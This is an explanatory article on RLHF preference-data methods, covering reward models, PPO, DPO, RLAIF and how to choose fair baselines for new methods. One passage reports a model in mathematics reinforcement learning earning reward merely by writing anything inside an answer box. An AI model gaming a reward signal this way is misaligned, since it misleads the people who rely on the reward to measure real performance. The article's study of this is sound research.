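# Baselines and fair comparisons when evaluating new preference-data methods for RLHF

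## How preference data is made and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the better one more probable. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as the de facto standard for aligning language models with human preferences.

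A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. A preference-data method is a procedure for producing such pairs. Researchers keep proposing new methods, partly because human comparisons are expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of one comparison by a language model at under a cent. Anyone who proposes a new method has to show that a model trained on its pairs beats some alternative, called the baseline. The right baseline depends on what the proposer claims.

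### From a prompt to a labelled pair

Training starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. A base model continues the text it is given, so it often doesn't properly answer a question. Most pipelines therefore first apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses. These responses may come from people or from a stronger model, called the teacher.

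The starting checkpoint, the model from which preference training begins, is usually the model produced by SFT. Some experiments skip SFT and use the base model as the starting checkpoint. When an experiment does include SFT, measuring gains over the starting checkpoint rather than the base model excludes SFT's contribution.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this pipeline to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to label data. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good responses, and the comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts with rankings of model outputs. The final reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

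Suppose a user asks, "My sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover. Should I throw it out?" The starting checkpoint writes a response by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at random, according to its learned probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different responses. Response A explains that an underfed starter often smells like this and gives a feeding schedule, while response B advises the user to throw it out and start again. The labeller, the person or model that compares the two, picks A, so A becomes the "chosen" response and B the "rejected" one.

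As Lambert points out, the label "chosen" records only which of two responses was better, and both may be right or both may be wrong. The label usually doesn't record how much better the chosen response was. Some early projects asked people to mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a binary choice before training.

### From labels to scores

Preference labels cover only responses that have been compared. To score other responses, the classic pipeline uses a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The reward model commonly starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that produces the score.

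To turn labels into scores, researchers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also adopt:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the probability that the labeller picks A is $e^{2.0} / (e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65)$, or about 82%.

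Training runs this in reverse: the labels are known, and the algorithm looks for scores that would make them probable. It minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability and gives the same 82% as before. With the scores above, the sourdough pair contributes a loss of about 0.20. Had the labeller picked B, the same scores would give a loss of about 1.70, and training would push much harder to change them. A wrong label can do real damage where the reward model is otherwise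 confident.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. If both sourdough responses scored 100 points higher, the probability would still be 82%. The average scores from two reward models trained on different datasets are therefore not on a common scale, so a researcher cannot use them to compare the datasets.

### From scores to a policy

The language model in training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the next action. In this case the action is the next token. The policy starts as a copy of the starting checkpoint, and the aim is to raise its scores without letting it wander too far:

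$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} \left[ \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$ and assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$ given prompt $x$. In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only prompts, and the policy generates the responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that shift is penalized.

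The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

Most early RLHF projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for this step. The standard approach subtracts the penalty from each response's score, so PPO maximises $r_\phi(x, y) - \beta(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to give response A, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 10$, or about 0.23, which reduces a score of 2.0 to about 1.77.

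Reinforcement learning textbooks also use "baseline" to mean a predicted reward that the algorithm subtracts from the actual reward. PPO implementations usually train an additional network, a value function, to predict the reward the policy can expect. The algorithm then reinforces a response according to how far its reward exceeds the prediction, which makes the updates less noisy. This baseline is part of the optimiser and is unrelated to an experimental baseline, which is a separate system or procedure that a new method has to beat.

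### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the objective above: for any scoring function $r$, the policy that maximises it exactly is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. They rearrange this to express the score in terms of the policy. The score of a response becomes $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model. With $\rho(y)$ as shorthand for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y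 \mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ again as the average over preference pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E} \left[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big) \right]$$

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logs are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the policy gives the chosen sourdough response twice its original probability and the rejected response half its original probability. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on that pair falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.63, and training will keep raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The loss has no separate KL term, but the KL constraint still acts through the reference model in the two ratios.

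The updates also give more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simplified version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

### Prompts, responses and labels

A preference pair has three ingredients, and a preference-data method can change any of them.

The prompts determine which tasks the policy is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers who were trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. Nearly 46% of the prompts in their comparison data were requests for a piece of writing, and under 3% were questions about a supplied text. Contractors had to write prompts for the first InstructGPT models, because customers seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3.

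Responses can come from the starting checkpoint, other models, people, or a mixture. Lambert reports that pairs work best when they are "on-policy", meaning here that the responses come from the model in training or a closely related model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found an exception in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, where pairing one response from the SFT model with one from a stronger teacher produced better policies than pairing two from the SFT model.

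Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) differs from RLHF in that a language model, rather than people, labels the pairs of responses. The simplest form of RLAIF changes nothing else, so people and a model can label the same prompts and responses. Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that introduced the term RLAIF, gives the labelling model a principle from a written list and has it pick the response that fits the principle better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but carry biases that training can pass on to the policy.

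Many methods change both how responses are generated and how they are labelled. Lambert describes building a preference pair from a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model answers once with the letter rule in the prompt and once without it. The first answer becomes the chosen response, the second becomes the rejected one, and the finished pair includes the prompt with the rule. The label depends only on which prompt produced each poem, so if the model ignores the rule in the first run, the label is wrong and no labeller checks it.

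Context distillation also relies on an altered prompt, but it produces no pairs. A researcher adds a helpful instruction to the prompt (for the sourdough question, perhaps "answer as an experienced baker who hates waste"), collects the response, deletes the instruction, and runs SFT on the original prompt with that response. The policy learns to answer as if the instruction were still there. In terms of the three ingredients, context distillation changes the response and has no rejected alternative or label. It is a natural baseline for any method that creates pairs by adding instructions to prompts, since the instructions might account for most of that method's improvement.

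### Judging data through a trained policy

Researchers can inspect preference data directly, for instance by checking how often its labels agree with those of careful human readers, but high agreement does not show that a model will learn anything useful from the data. They therefore normally train a policy on the data and evaluate it, often by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to another system's. The result depends on the data and also on every choice made in training the policy and generating its responses.

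The formula for the ideal policy shows how large that dependence can be. Response A scored 1.5 points more than response B, so training to the exact optimum would multiply the odds of A over B by $e^{1.5/\beta}$, which is about 4.5 when $\beta$ is 1, about 20 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and more than three million when $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the same pairs and scores can still produce a policy that stays close to the starting checkpoint or one that moves far from it. The starting checkpoint also matters, because the formula multiplies its probabilities by a factor that depends on the score. A good response that the checkpoint would almost never produce can remain rare even with a high score.

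DPO is another example. Lambert recalls that it was published in May 2023 but did not succeed widely until people had worked out which data to use and found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates (the learning rate is the size of each training step). Before then, a good dataset tested with an ordinary learning rate could easily have looked bad.

The choice of model can also mislead. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues applied the same RLAIF procedure to several pretrained models. They found that AI feedback could raise a model's win rate by more than ten percentage points compared with SFT on GPT-3.5 responses. With GPT-4 as the labeller, Llama 7B gained far less than the other models. A team that tested only Llama 7B might have concluded that the labels were nearly worthless.

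Some of the preference data's effect can be hidden in the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference for DPO. When a public dataset's SFT model is unavailable, they first train a reference model to reproduce the chosen responses. This step is SFT on the chosen half of the preference data, so a policy trained this way has already learned from those responses before DPO begins.

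## Choosing baselines to match the claim

When a trained policy beats another system, the preference data is only one possible cause. Before training anything, a researcher can write down the claim, list the other possible causes of the same result, and choose for each one a baseline that would score just as well if that were the true cause.

Suppose a team samples eight responses to each prompt, uses a rule to pick the two most informative ones, has a language model label that pair, and trains a policy with DPO. The policy beats the starting checkpoint on 65% of test prompts, and the team concludes that its rule finds valuable comparisons. But a policy trained on randomly picked pairs might also win about 65% of the time, which would mean the rule didn't help. Or the benefit might come from the preferred response in each pair alone, in which case SFT on those responses would reproduce it.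 Comparing the policy only with the starting checkpoint can't separate these explanations, because the policy would win under any of them.

The table below gives a suitable baseline for each of nine common claims.

| Claim | Baseline | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The data helps at all | Starting checkpoint | The model could already do this before preference training |
| Training does more than prompting | Base model with a carefully written prompt | A good prompt would bring out the same behaviour |
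| The labels beat ordinary AI labels | RLAIF on the same prompts and responses | Any competent labelling model would give the same gain |
| The method can replace people | Human labels on the same prompts and responses | The new labels are cheaper but worse |
| Preferences add something to demonstrations | SFT on the chosen responses or on a teacher's responses | Good responses do all the work, and the rejected ones add nothing |
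| The selection rule is clever | Random selection from the same pool, with the same number of labels | Any pairs from the pool would do |
| Training beats search | Best-of-n: draw n responses from the starting checkpoint and keep the one a reward model scores highest | Picking from many samples gives the same quality without training the policy |
| Pairs built from altered prompts teach more than the prompts do | Context distillation with the same extra instruction | The instruction accounts for the gain |
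| The method is better value | Rival data bought with the same money | The gain comes from spending more |

Many claims need baselines from more than one row. For example, the claim that a method is "a cheap substitute for human labels" needs a comparison with human labels on the same responses and another at equal cost.

### How the choice of rival changes the result

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied which two responses to a prompt are most worth labelling. Thirty open-weight models responded to every prompt, a selection rule picked two of the responses, and a language model judged them. They then used DPO to train the same starting checkpoint on each rule's pairs. Random selection drew from the same thirty responses, so it differed from the other rules only in which pair it picked.

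The two new rules in the paper select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. They raised the starting checkpoint's average score on four benchmarks by 0.127 and 0.120. Three older rules, from research on finding the best option through paired comparisons, raised it by only 0.016 to 0.023. If Melikidze and colleagues had compared their rules only with these, the new rules would have looked at least five times as effective. But random selection raised the average by 0.046, so the new rules were less than three times as effective as random selection, and the older rules were worse than it.

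Another rival, DeltaQwen, needs no labelling. It pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's answer is better. DeltaQwen raised the average by 0.137, slightly more than either new rule. But when Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models on the same datasets, DeltaQwen did much worse than random selection. The best rule therefore depends on whether the claim is about policies or reward models.

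Methods that produce the same number of pairs can also require different amounts of labelling. For each pair, random selection needs judgements of two responses. The rule behind UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset, needs four, and a rule that pairs the best of the thirty responses with the worst needs all thirty. If a team claims that its method saves labels, it should give the method and its baselines the same number of judgements.

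In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human-labelled and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair cost $1.30 and a synthetic pair for their helpfulness task about one cent, so $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones. Earlier comparisons had typically matched the number of pairs. That is the right design for testing whether a model learns more from a human-labelled pair than from a synthetic one, but it doesn't help someone decide what to buy.

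Banerjee and colleagues also found that human datasets differ a great deal as baselines. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) infers preferences from Reddit scores, treating a comment as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. Policies trained on SHP performed worse than the untrained base model in all three model families. HelpSteer3 contains assistant responses that annotators compared under explicit guidelines, and policies trained on it kept improving as the budget grew. Because SHP reflects Reddit votes on forum comments, beating it is weak evidence that a method could replace trained annotators.

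### What recent papers compare with

Recent work often studies how to select preference pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, ask which pairs in an existing dataset are worth keeping for a particular model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out which pairs to send to annotators, given that extra responses cost little and human labels cost a lot. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule that first selects prompts where the policy is uncertain and then filters pairs by the gap between the two responses' reward scores.

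Other papers change the labels or the instructions behind them. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) adds probabilities from a separate preference model to the usual binary labels. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses people's stated reasons and values to write a constitution, the list of principles that guides a model's training.

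The next table covers these papers, the two discussed above and the 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues. They came from a search for recent work on preference data and are not a systematic sample, so the table can't show how common any baseline is.

| Paper | What varies | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues (2024) | Whether AI feedback follows SFT | SFT on a teacher's responses, across several pretrained models |
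| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) | Which existing pairs to keep | Starting checkpoint; full dataset; random subset of the same size; filtering by GPT-4 scores; filtering by a reward model; three published methods |
| Banerjee and colleagues (2026) | Human or synthetic data | Base model; human data at the same cost and at a much higher cost; mixtures of human and synthetic data |
| Melikidze and colleagues (2026) | Which two responses to label | Starting checkpoint; random selection; best against worst; the UltraFeedback rule and its original pairs; DeltaQwen; three older selection rules |
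| Han and colleagues (2026) | Which pairs to label before any feedback exists | Common rules for selecting pairs |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) | Which pairs to label during training | Random selection at the same budget |
| Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) | Either-or labels or probabilities | Starting checkpoint; DPO on the fixed dataset; DPO repeated on newly generated pairs |
| Bell and colleagues (2026) | The constitution | A constitution from an earlier method, and a model trained on it |

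Omitting a baseline matters more for some claims than for others. Neither Zhang, Wang and colleagues nor Melikidze and colleagues include human labels, further SFT on the chosen responses, or best-of-n in their main comparisons. Both teams make claims about selection, so the baseline they need most is random selection, which both include. But without the SFT baseline, their main comparisons can't show whether DPO on the selected pairs beats plain SFT on the chosen responses.

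Banerjee and colleagues' main comparisons use human and synthetic datasets that differ in prompts, responses and labels, and they don't train a policy on AI labels for the human datasets' responses. These comparisons can support a claim about which dataset to buy, but they can't establish whether people or language models are better labellers. The gains over the base model also include the effect of SFT.

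Bell and colleagues make a claim about a constitution, so they asked people to compare the new constitution directly with the baseline. Survey participants preferred the new one, but the models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on benchmarks, so the survey result is not evidence of a more capable model.

### Why papers choose the baselines they do

Cost rules out many human baselines. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) paid crowd-workers about $3,000 to label pairs for 10,000 prompts, plus $242 for each model that people evaluated. It left two of its learning methods out of the human evaluation because they had done poorly in cheaper tests. Language models could produce 1,000 labels for $6, compared with about $300 for people.

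Later teams have also used models in place of human labellers. Melikidze and colleagues use a language model so that they can run large controlled comparisons. In their controlled experiments, Zhang, Zhou and Cai train one "golden" reward model and use it both to label the pairs and to score the finished policies. The correct preferences are then known because the reward model defines them, but a policy that wins has only matched that model's preferences more closely.

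Researchers also can't rerun methods or models that haven't been released. Dubois and colleagues complained in 2023 that companies published little about their training methods and that no validated public implementations existed. It had only recently become known that Davinci003 was the only one of OpenAI's instruction-following models at the time that had used PPO. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly because a company could update a closed model during the study and partly because they needed exact token counts to calculate costs. This choice makes their work easier to repeat, but their results may not carry over to stronger closed models.

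Researchers make many of the remaining choices by convention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues follow earlier papers in running SFT on UltraChat-200k, then preference training on UltraFeedback, and in using random, GPT-4 and reward-model baselines. Shared setups make papers easier to compare, but they can also keep a weak baseline in use. Banerjee and colleagues judge helpfulness against the chosen responses in a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. One of their synthetic-data policies beat those responses about 88% of the time, which leaves little room to distinguish good methods from very good ones.

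Copying a competing method's published score takes less work than rerunning the method, but the copied score comes with another team's prompts, judge and sampling settings. It is unclear how often preference-data papers do this, and the nearest evidence comes from other fields. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The replicators found that the papers reported much lower scores for the models before this training than other sources did. Stoltz et al. also cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of these, 60 had understated how well the standard methods performed.

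Neither audit covered preference data. Both found under-reported scores for baselines that had been rerun rather than copied, so rerunning a baseline doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Stoltz and colleagues mention prompt wording, text-length cut-offs and errors in reading a model's answers as possible causes of low scores. If a rerun baseline falls well short of its published score, the researcher should find out why before claiming that a new method beats it.

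### AlpacaFarm and shared baselines

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers wouldn't have to write, tune and pay for every baseline from scratch. It combined simulated labellers, an automatic evaluation and working code for six methods that learn from pairwise feedback. All six started from LLaMA 7B after SFT on 10,000 demonstrations and trained on pairs of that model's responses to another 10,000 prompts.

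Two of the six methods train directly on the pairs. The simpler one continues SFT on the preferred responses. The other four use a reward model. They are PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration (SFT on the responses that best-of-n picks) and Quark, which trains on the highest-scoring group of responses.

Dubois and colleagues imitated a crowd of annotators by creating 13 simulated ones from different models and prompts and flipping 25% of the training labels at random. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as the pool did before the flips, but it was far too consistent. With human labels, policies improved and then got worse as training pushed the reward model's score higher. That decline never appeared with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, so a researcher using them might have concluded that more optimisation was always better.

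The evaluation compared each system with Davinci003 on 805 instructions. When humans provided the preference labels and judged the outputs, PPO raised the win rate from the SFT model's 44% to 55%. Best-of-n reached 51%, more than half of PPO's gain, without further training the policy. However, it generated 1,024 responses for every instruction, which would be too expensive for most daily use.

Dubois and colleagues then tested whether simulation ranks methods in the same order as people do. Across eleven systems, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. This figure is easy to overinterpret because some of the eleven, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, were existing models that they hadn't trained. For these, the two rankings differed only in who judged the outputs. Without them, the correlation was 0.94. The remaining systems included SFT models that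 had learned from no preference labels. Only four methods learned from feedback in both settings, and they finished in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

The systems were also far apart in quality, with human win rates from 6.5% for LLaMA 7B before SFT to 69.8% for GPT-4. Even a crude judge can put systems that different in roughly the right order. The simulator misranked systems that were closer in quality. With human judges, the model trained on 10,000 SFT examples had a higher win rate than the one trained on 52,000 (44.3% vs. 40.7%), but with simulated judges it had a lower one (36.7% vs. 39.2%). Many papers on new methods report improvements of about that size.

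AlpacaFarm's six methods differ in how they learn from preference pairs, but the pairs stay the same apart from the switch between human and simulated labels. The correlation between its simulated and human results is therefore no evidence that the simulator would rank two preference datasets as people would.

It also doesn't establish that simulated labels can replace human ones. A PPO policy trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons judged by people, no better than the SFT model it started from. A policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, five points below one trained on human labels. Dubois and colleagues also note that they trained only LLaMA 7B models and tested them on fairly simple, single-turn instructions.

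No later testbed has clearly replaced AlpacaFarm. Several of the same researchers went on to produce AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark used by Zhang, Wang and colleagues; Melikidze and colleagues; and Zhang, Zhou and Cai, but using the same benchmark doesn't ensure that papers compare against the same baselines. ActiveUltraFeedback comes closest for preference data. Melikidze and colleagues offer it as a platform where others can swap in new selection rules, uncertainty estimates and judges, and they have released their code and datasets. It tests the choice of pairs, which AlpacaFarm held fixed. But a language model provides the labels in its published experiments, so those results can't support a claim that a method replaces human annotators.

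## Comparing against the base model before fine-tuning

A comparison with the base model shows whether the whole training procedure improved the model. The policies that Banerjee and colleagues trained on Reddit votes did worse than the base model, and comparing the trained policies only with each other could have hidden that.

Comparing against the base model also checks the other baselines. Suppose a new method beats RLAIF on 70% of prompts. That result is informative if the RLAIF policy comfortably beats the base model. But if the RLAIF policy loses to the base model, its training run probably went wrong, perhaps because of a bad learning rate or swapped labels, and beating it means little. The evaluation of RLCD, a 2023 method that makes preference pairs from contrasting prompts, includes LLaMA without fine-tuning as a sanity check.

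Beating the base model is weak evidence that a new dataset is good. In AlpacaFarm, SFT alone raised LLaMA 7B's win rate from 6.5% to 44%, so almost any training on sensible responses would have produced a large gain. A win over the base model is stronger evidence if the researcher tried hard to get good answers out of that model.

### A bare prompt

In the weakest version of this baseline, the evaluator gives the base model only the user's question and judges the text that follows. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four common results: the model repeats the question, makes up more questions, adds more context, or answers in a form that people dislike. Given the question about the sourdough starter, a base model might continue with "I've had it for three weeks and I feed it rye flour", as if completing a forum post. With a better prompt, the same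 model might explain well how to feed a starter.

Base models also often fail to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score rose from 3.2% to 43.6% after reinforcement learning on a single maths problem. One problem can't have taught the model that much mathematics. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) found that nearly all of this base model's outputs ran until they hit the token limit, so much of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer in a readable form.

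The same thing can happen with preference data. If the base model gives a correct answer followed by six invented questions, a judge will probably prefer a trained policy that gives the same answer and stops. The new dataset then gets credit for an improvement that training on any collection of tidy responses would have produced.

### A template and a few examples

A fairer comparison gives the base model a template that marks where the question ends and the answer begins, and puts a few example answers before the user's question. Lin and colleagues built such a prompt, called URIAL.

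"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" took responses from Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, and measured how the base model ranked each token. Over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often stylistic words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or the openings of refusals. This method makes the two models look somewhat more alike than they are, because the base model is always continuing the chat model's text and never has to recover from a bad start of its own.

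The URIAL prompt begins with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with answers. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with an engaging restatement of the question, a numbered list where suitable, and a friendly summary. One question asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer explains the ethical problem and suggests a constructive alternative. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every user, so a computer can process it once and reuse the result.

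Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 that invited harmful answers. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to the other 200 on safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | Template only | URIAL | Developer's tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
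| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral-7b | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 points higher on average than the base model with the template alone, but only 0.14 points higher than the base model with URIAL. Nearly a third of URIAL's improvement came from safety, which rose from 1.57 to 4.29, but helpfulness also rose, from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the chat model's 4.10. The style of the example answers mattered a great deal, since the average was only 3.18 when they were plain.

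These scores may overstate URIAL's quality, since Lin and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's style and used OpenAI's models for scoring. However, their human comparisons agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time. They don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for fine-tuning, which they expect tasks such as coding, mathematics and interactive agents to still need. The tuned models in the table are the developers' own releases, trained on different data with different aims, so we can't tell from the table what preference data contributed.

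In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on URIAL by choosing the examples systematically. They measured how much each candidate example changed a judge's scores on 50 validation prompts, had GPT-4o rewrite the best candidates in several styles, and searched for a good combination of three. The best all-round set contained two informative answers and one refusal that still offered useful advice. With GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 4.16 against URIAL's 4.15 on Llama-2-7b, 4.60 against 4.50 on Mistral-7b, and 3.48 against 3.51 on OLMo-7B on the rest of Lin and colleagues' test set.

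A set with no refusal did better on MT-Bench, a two-turn test scored out of 10, beating URIAL by 0.23 to 0.32 points. But it cut Llama-2-7b's safety score from 4.42 to 2.81. Hua and colleagues also report that base Mistral-7b with a RIDE prompt outperformed Mistral's own instruction-tuned model on all three of their test sets. They attribute RIDE's better scores to content rather than length, but length could explain some of the difference, since Mistral's highest-scoring RIDE answers averaged 277 words on one of those test sets and its URIAL answers averaged 197.

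The extra work improved the average on Lin and colleagues' test by at most a tenth of a point, so URIAL is a reasonable default. The base models in both studies date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results don't show how close a prompted base model would come to the chat models of 2026. A team that tries several learning rates for its own method should still try several prompts for the base model, using the same validation set.

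### Understated scores for base models

The closest evidence on how much a poor base-model evaluation can distort results comes from reinforcement learning for mathematics, where a program rewards the model for a correct final answer. In their 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took seven widely shared papers of this kind and compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the score from the model's official release or another group's standardised re-evaluation.

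Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the base model than a proper evaluation gives. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the properly evaluated base model. Chandak and colleagues suggest possible causes for the low scores, including poor prompts, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short output limits and programs that failed to find the model's answer.

Two of the seven papers tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that it scored 49.4% before training, and Wang and colleagues reported 51.0%. Chandak and colleagues reported 64.3%, close to the 63.6% and 64.8% that two other reinforcement learning papers had reported. The table shows how the gains change if 64.3% is the right starting point.

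| Training | Trained score | Gain over the paper's base score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, reward for correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
| Shao and colleagues, reward for using an answer box | 63.2% | 13.8 points | −1.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | 79.4% | 28.4 points | 15.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues, 1,209 problems | 81.0% | 30.0 points | 16.7 points |

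In the second row, the model earned the reward by writing anything inside the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final answer. Training on that reward appears to help if we compare the result with the base score reported in the paper, but not if we use the re-measured base score.

The last column subtracts one team's score from another's, which is a weakness. A better evaluation might also have raised the trained models' scores, in which case the gains would shrink less or not at all. In a discussion of the essay, Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-evaluating everything in one setup would be better, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. The essay therefore gives reason to doubt the gains but does not show that they are false.

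Shao and colleagues took up the problem of differing base scores in a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They found that using meaningless LaTeX placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, which implies a score of about 69% with no training. They maintain that their training results hold under several prompts, and the abstract of *Spurious Rewards* as accepted for ICML 2026 still gives the gain from correct rewards as 29.1 points.

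Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large part of the improvement from their full dataset came from fixing the format of the answers. They also found that numerical precision affected the base score. Before any training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% as downloaded and 39.6% when their training software saved it at higher precision. They used the lower figure as their starting point. The 3.6-point difference is small beside their gain of nearly 38 points, but many preference-data papers claim improvements of about that size.

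Lyu avoided mixing evaluation setups by scoring the same outputs twice. He used publicly released pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the model trained from it with reinforcement learning. On one multiple-choice science question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the letter B in a LaTeX box. A scoring program that reads only boxes marks the base model's answer wrong.

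On 500 questions from that benchmark, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training. Lyu's program, which reads an answer in either form, measured a gain of 9.8 points. The other 20.8 points, 68% of the larger gain, came from a change in where the model wrote its answer.

Across 46 comparisons involving four pairs of 7B models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. The share was 77% when language models read the answers instead, without knowing which system had written each one. Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt helped only a little, leaving the share at 79%.

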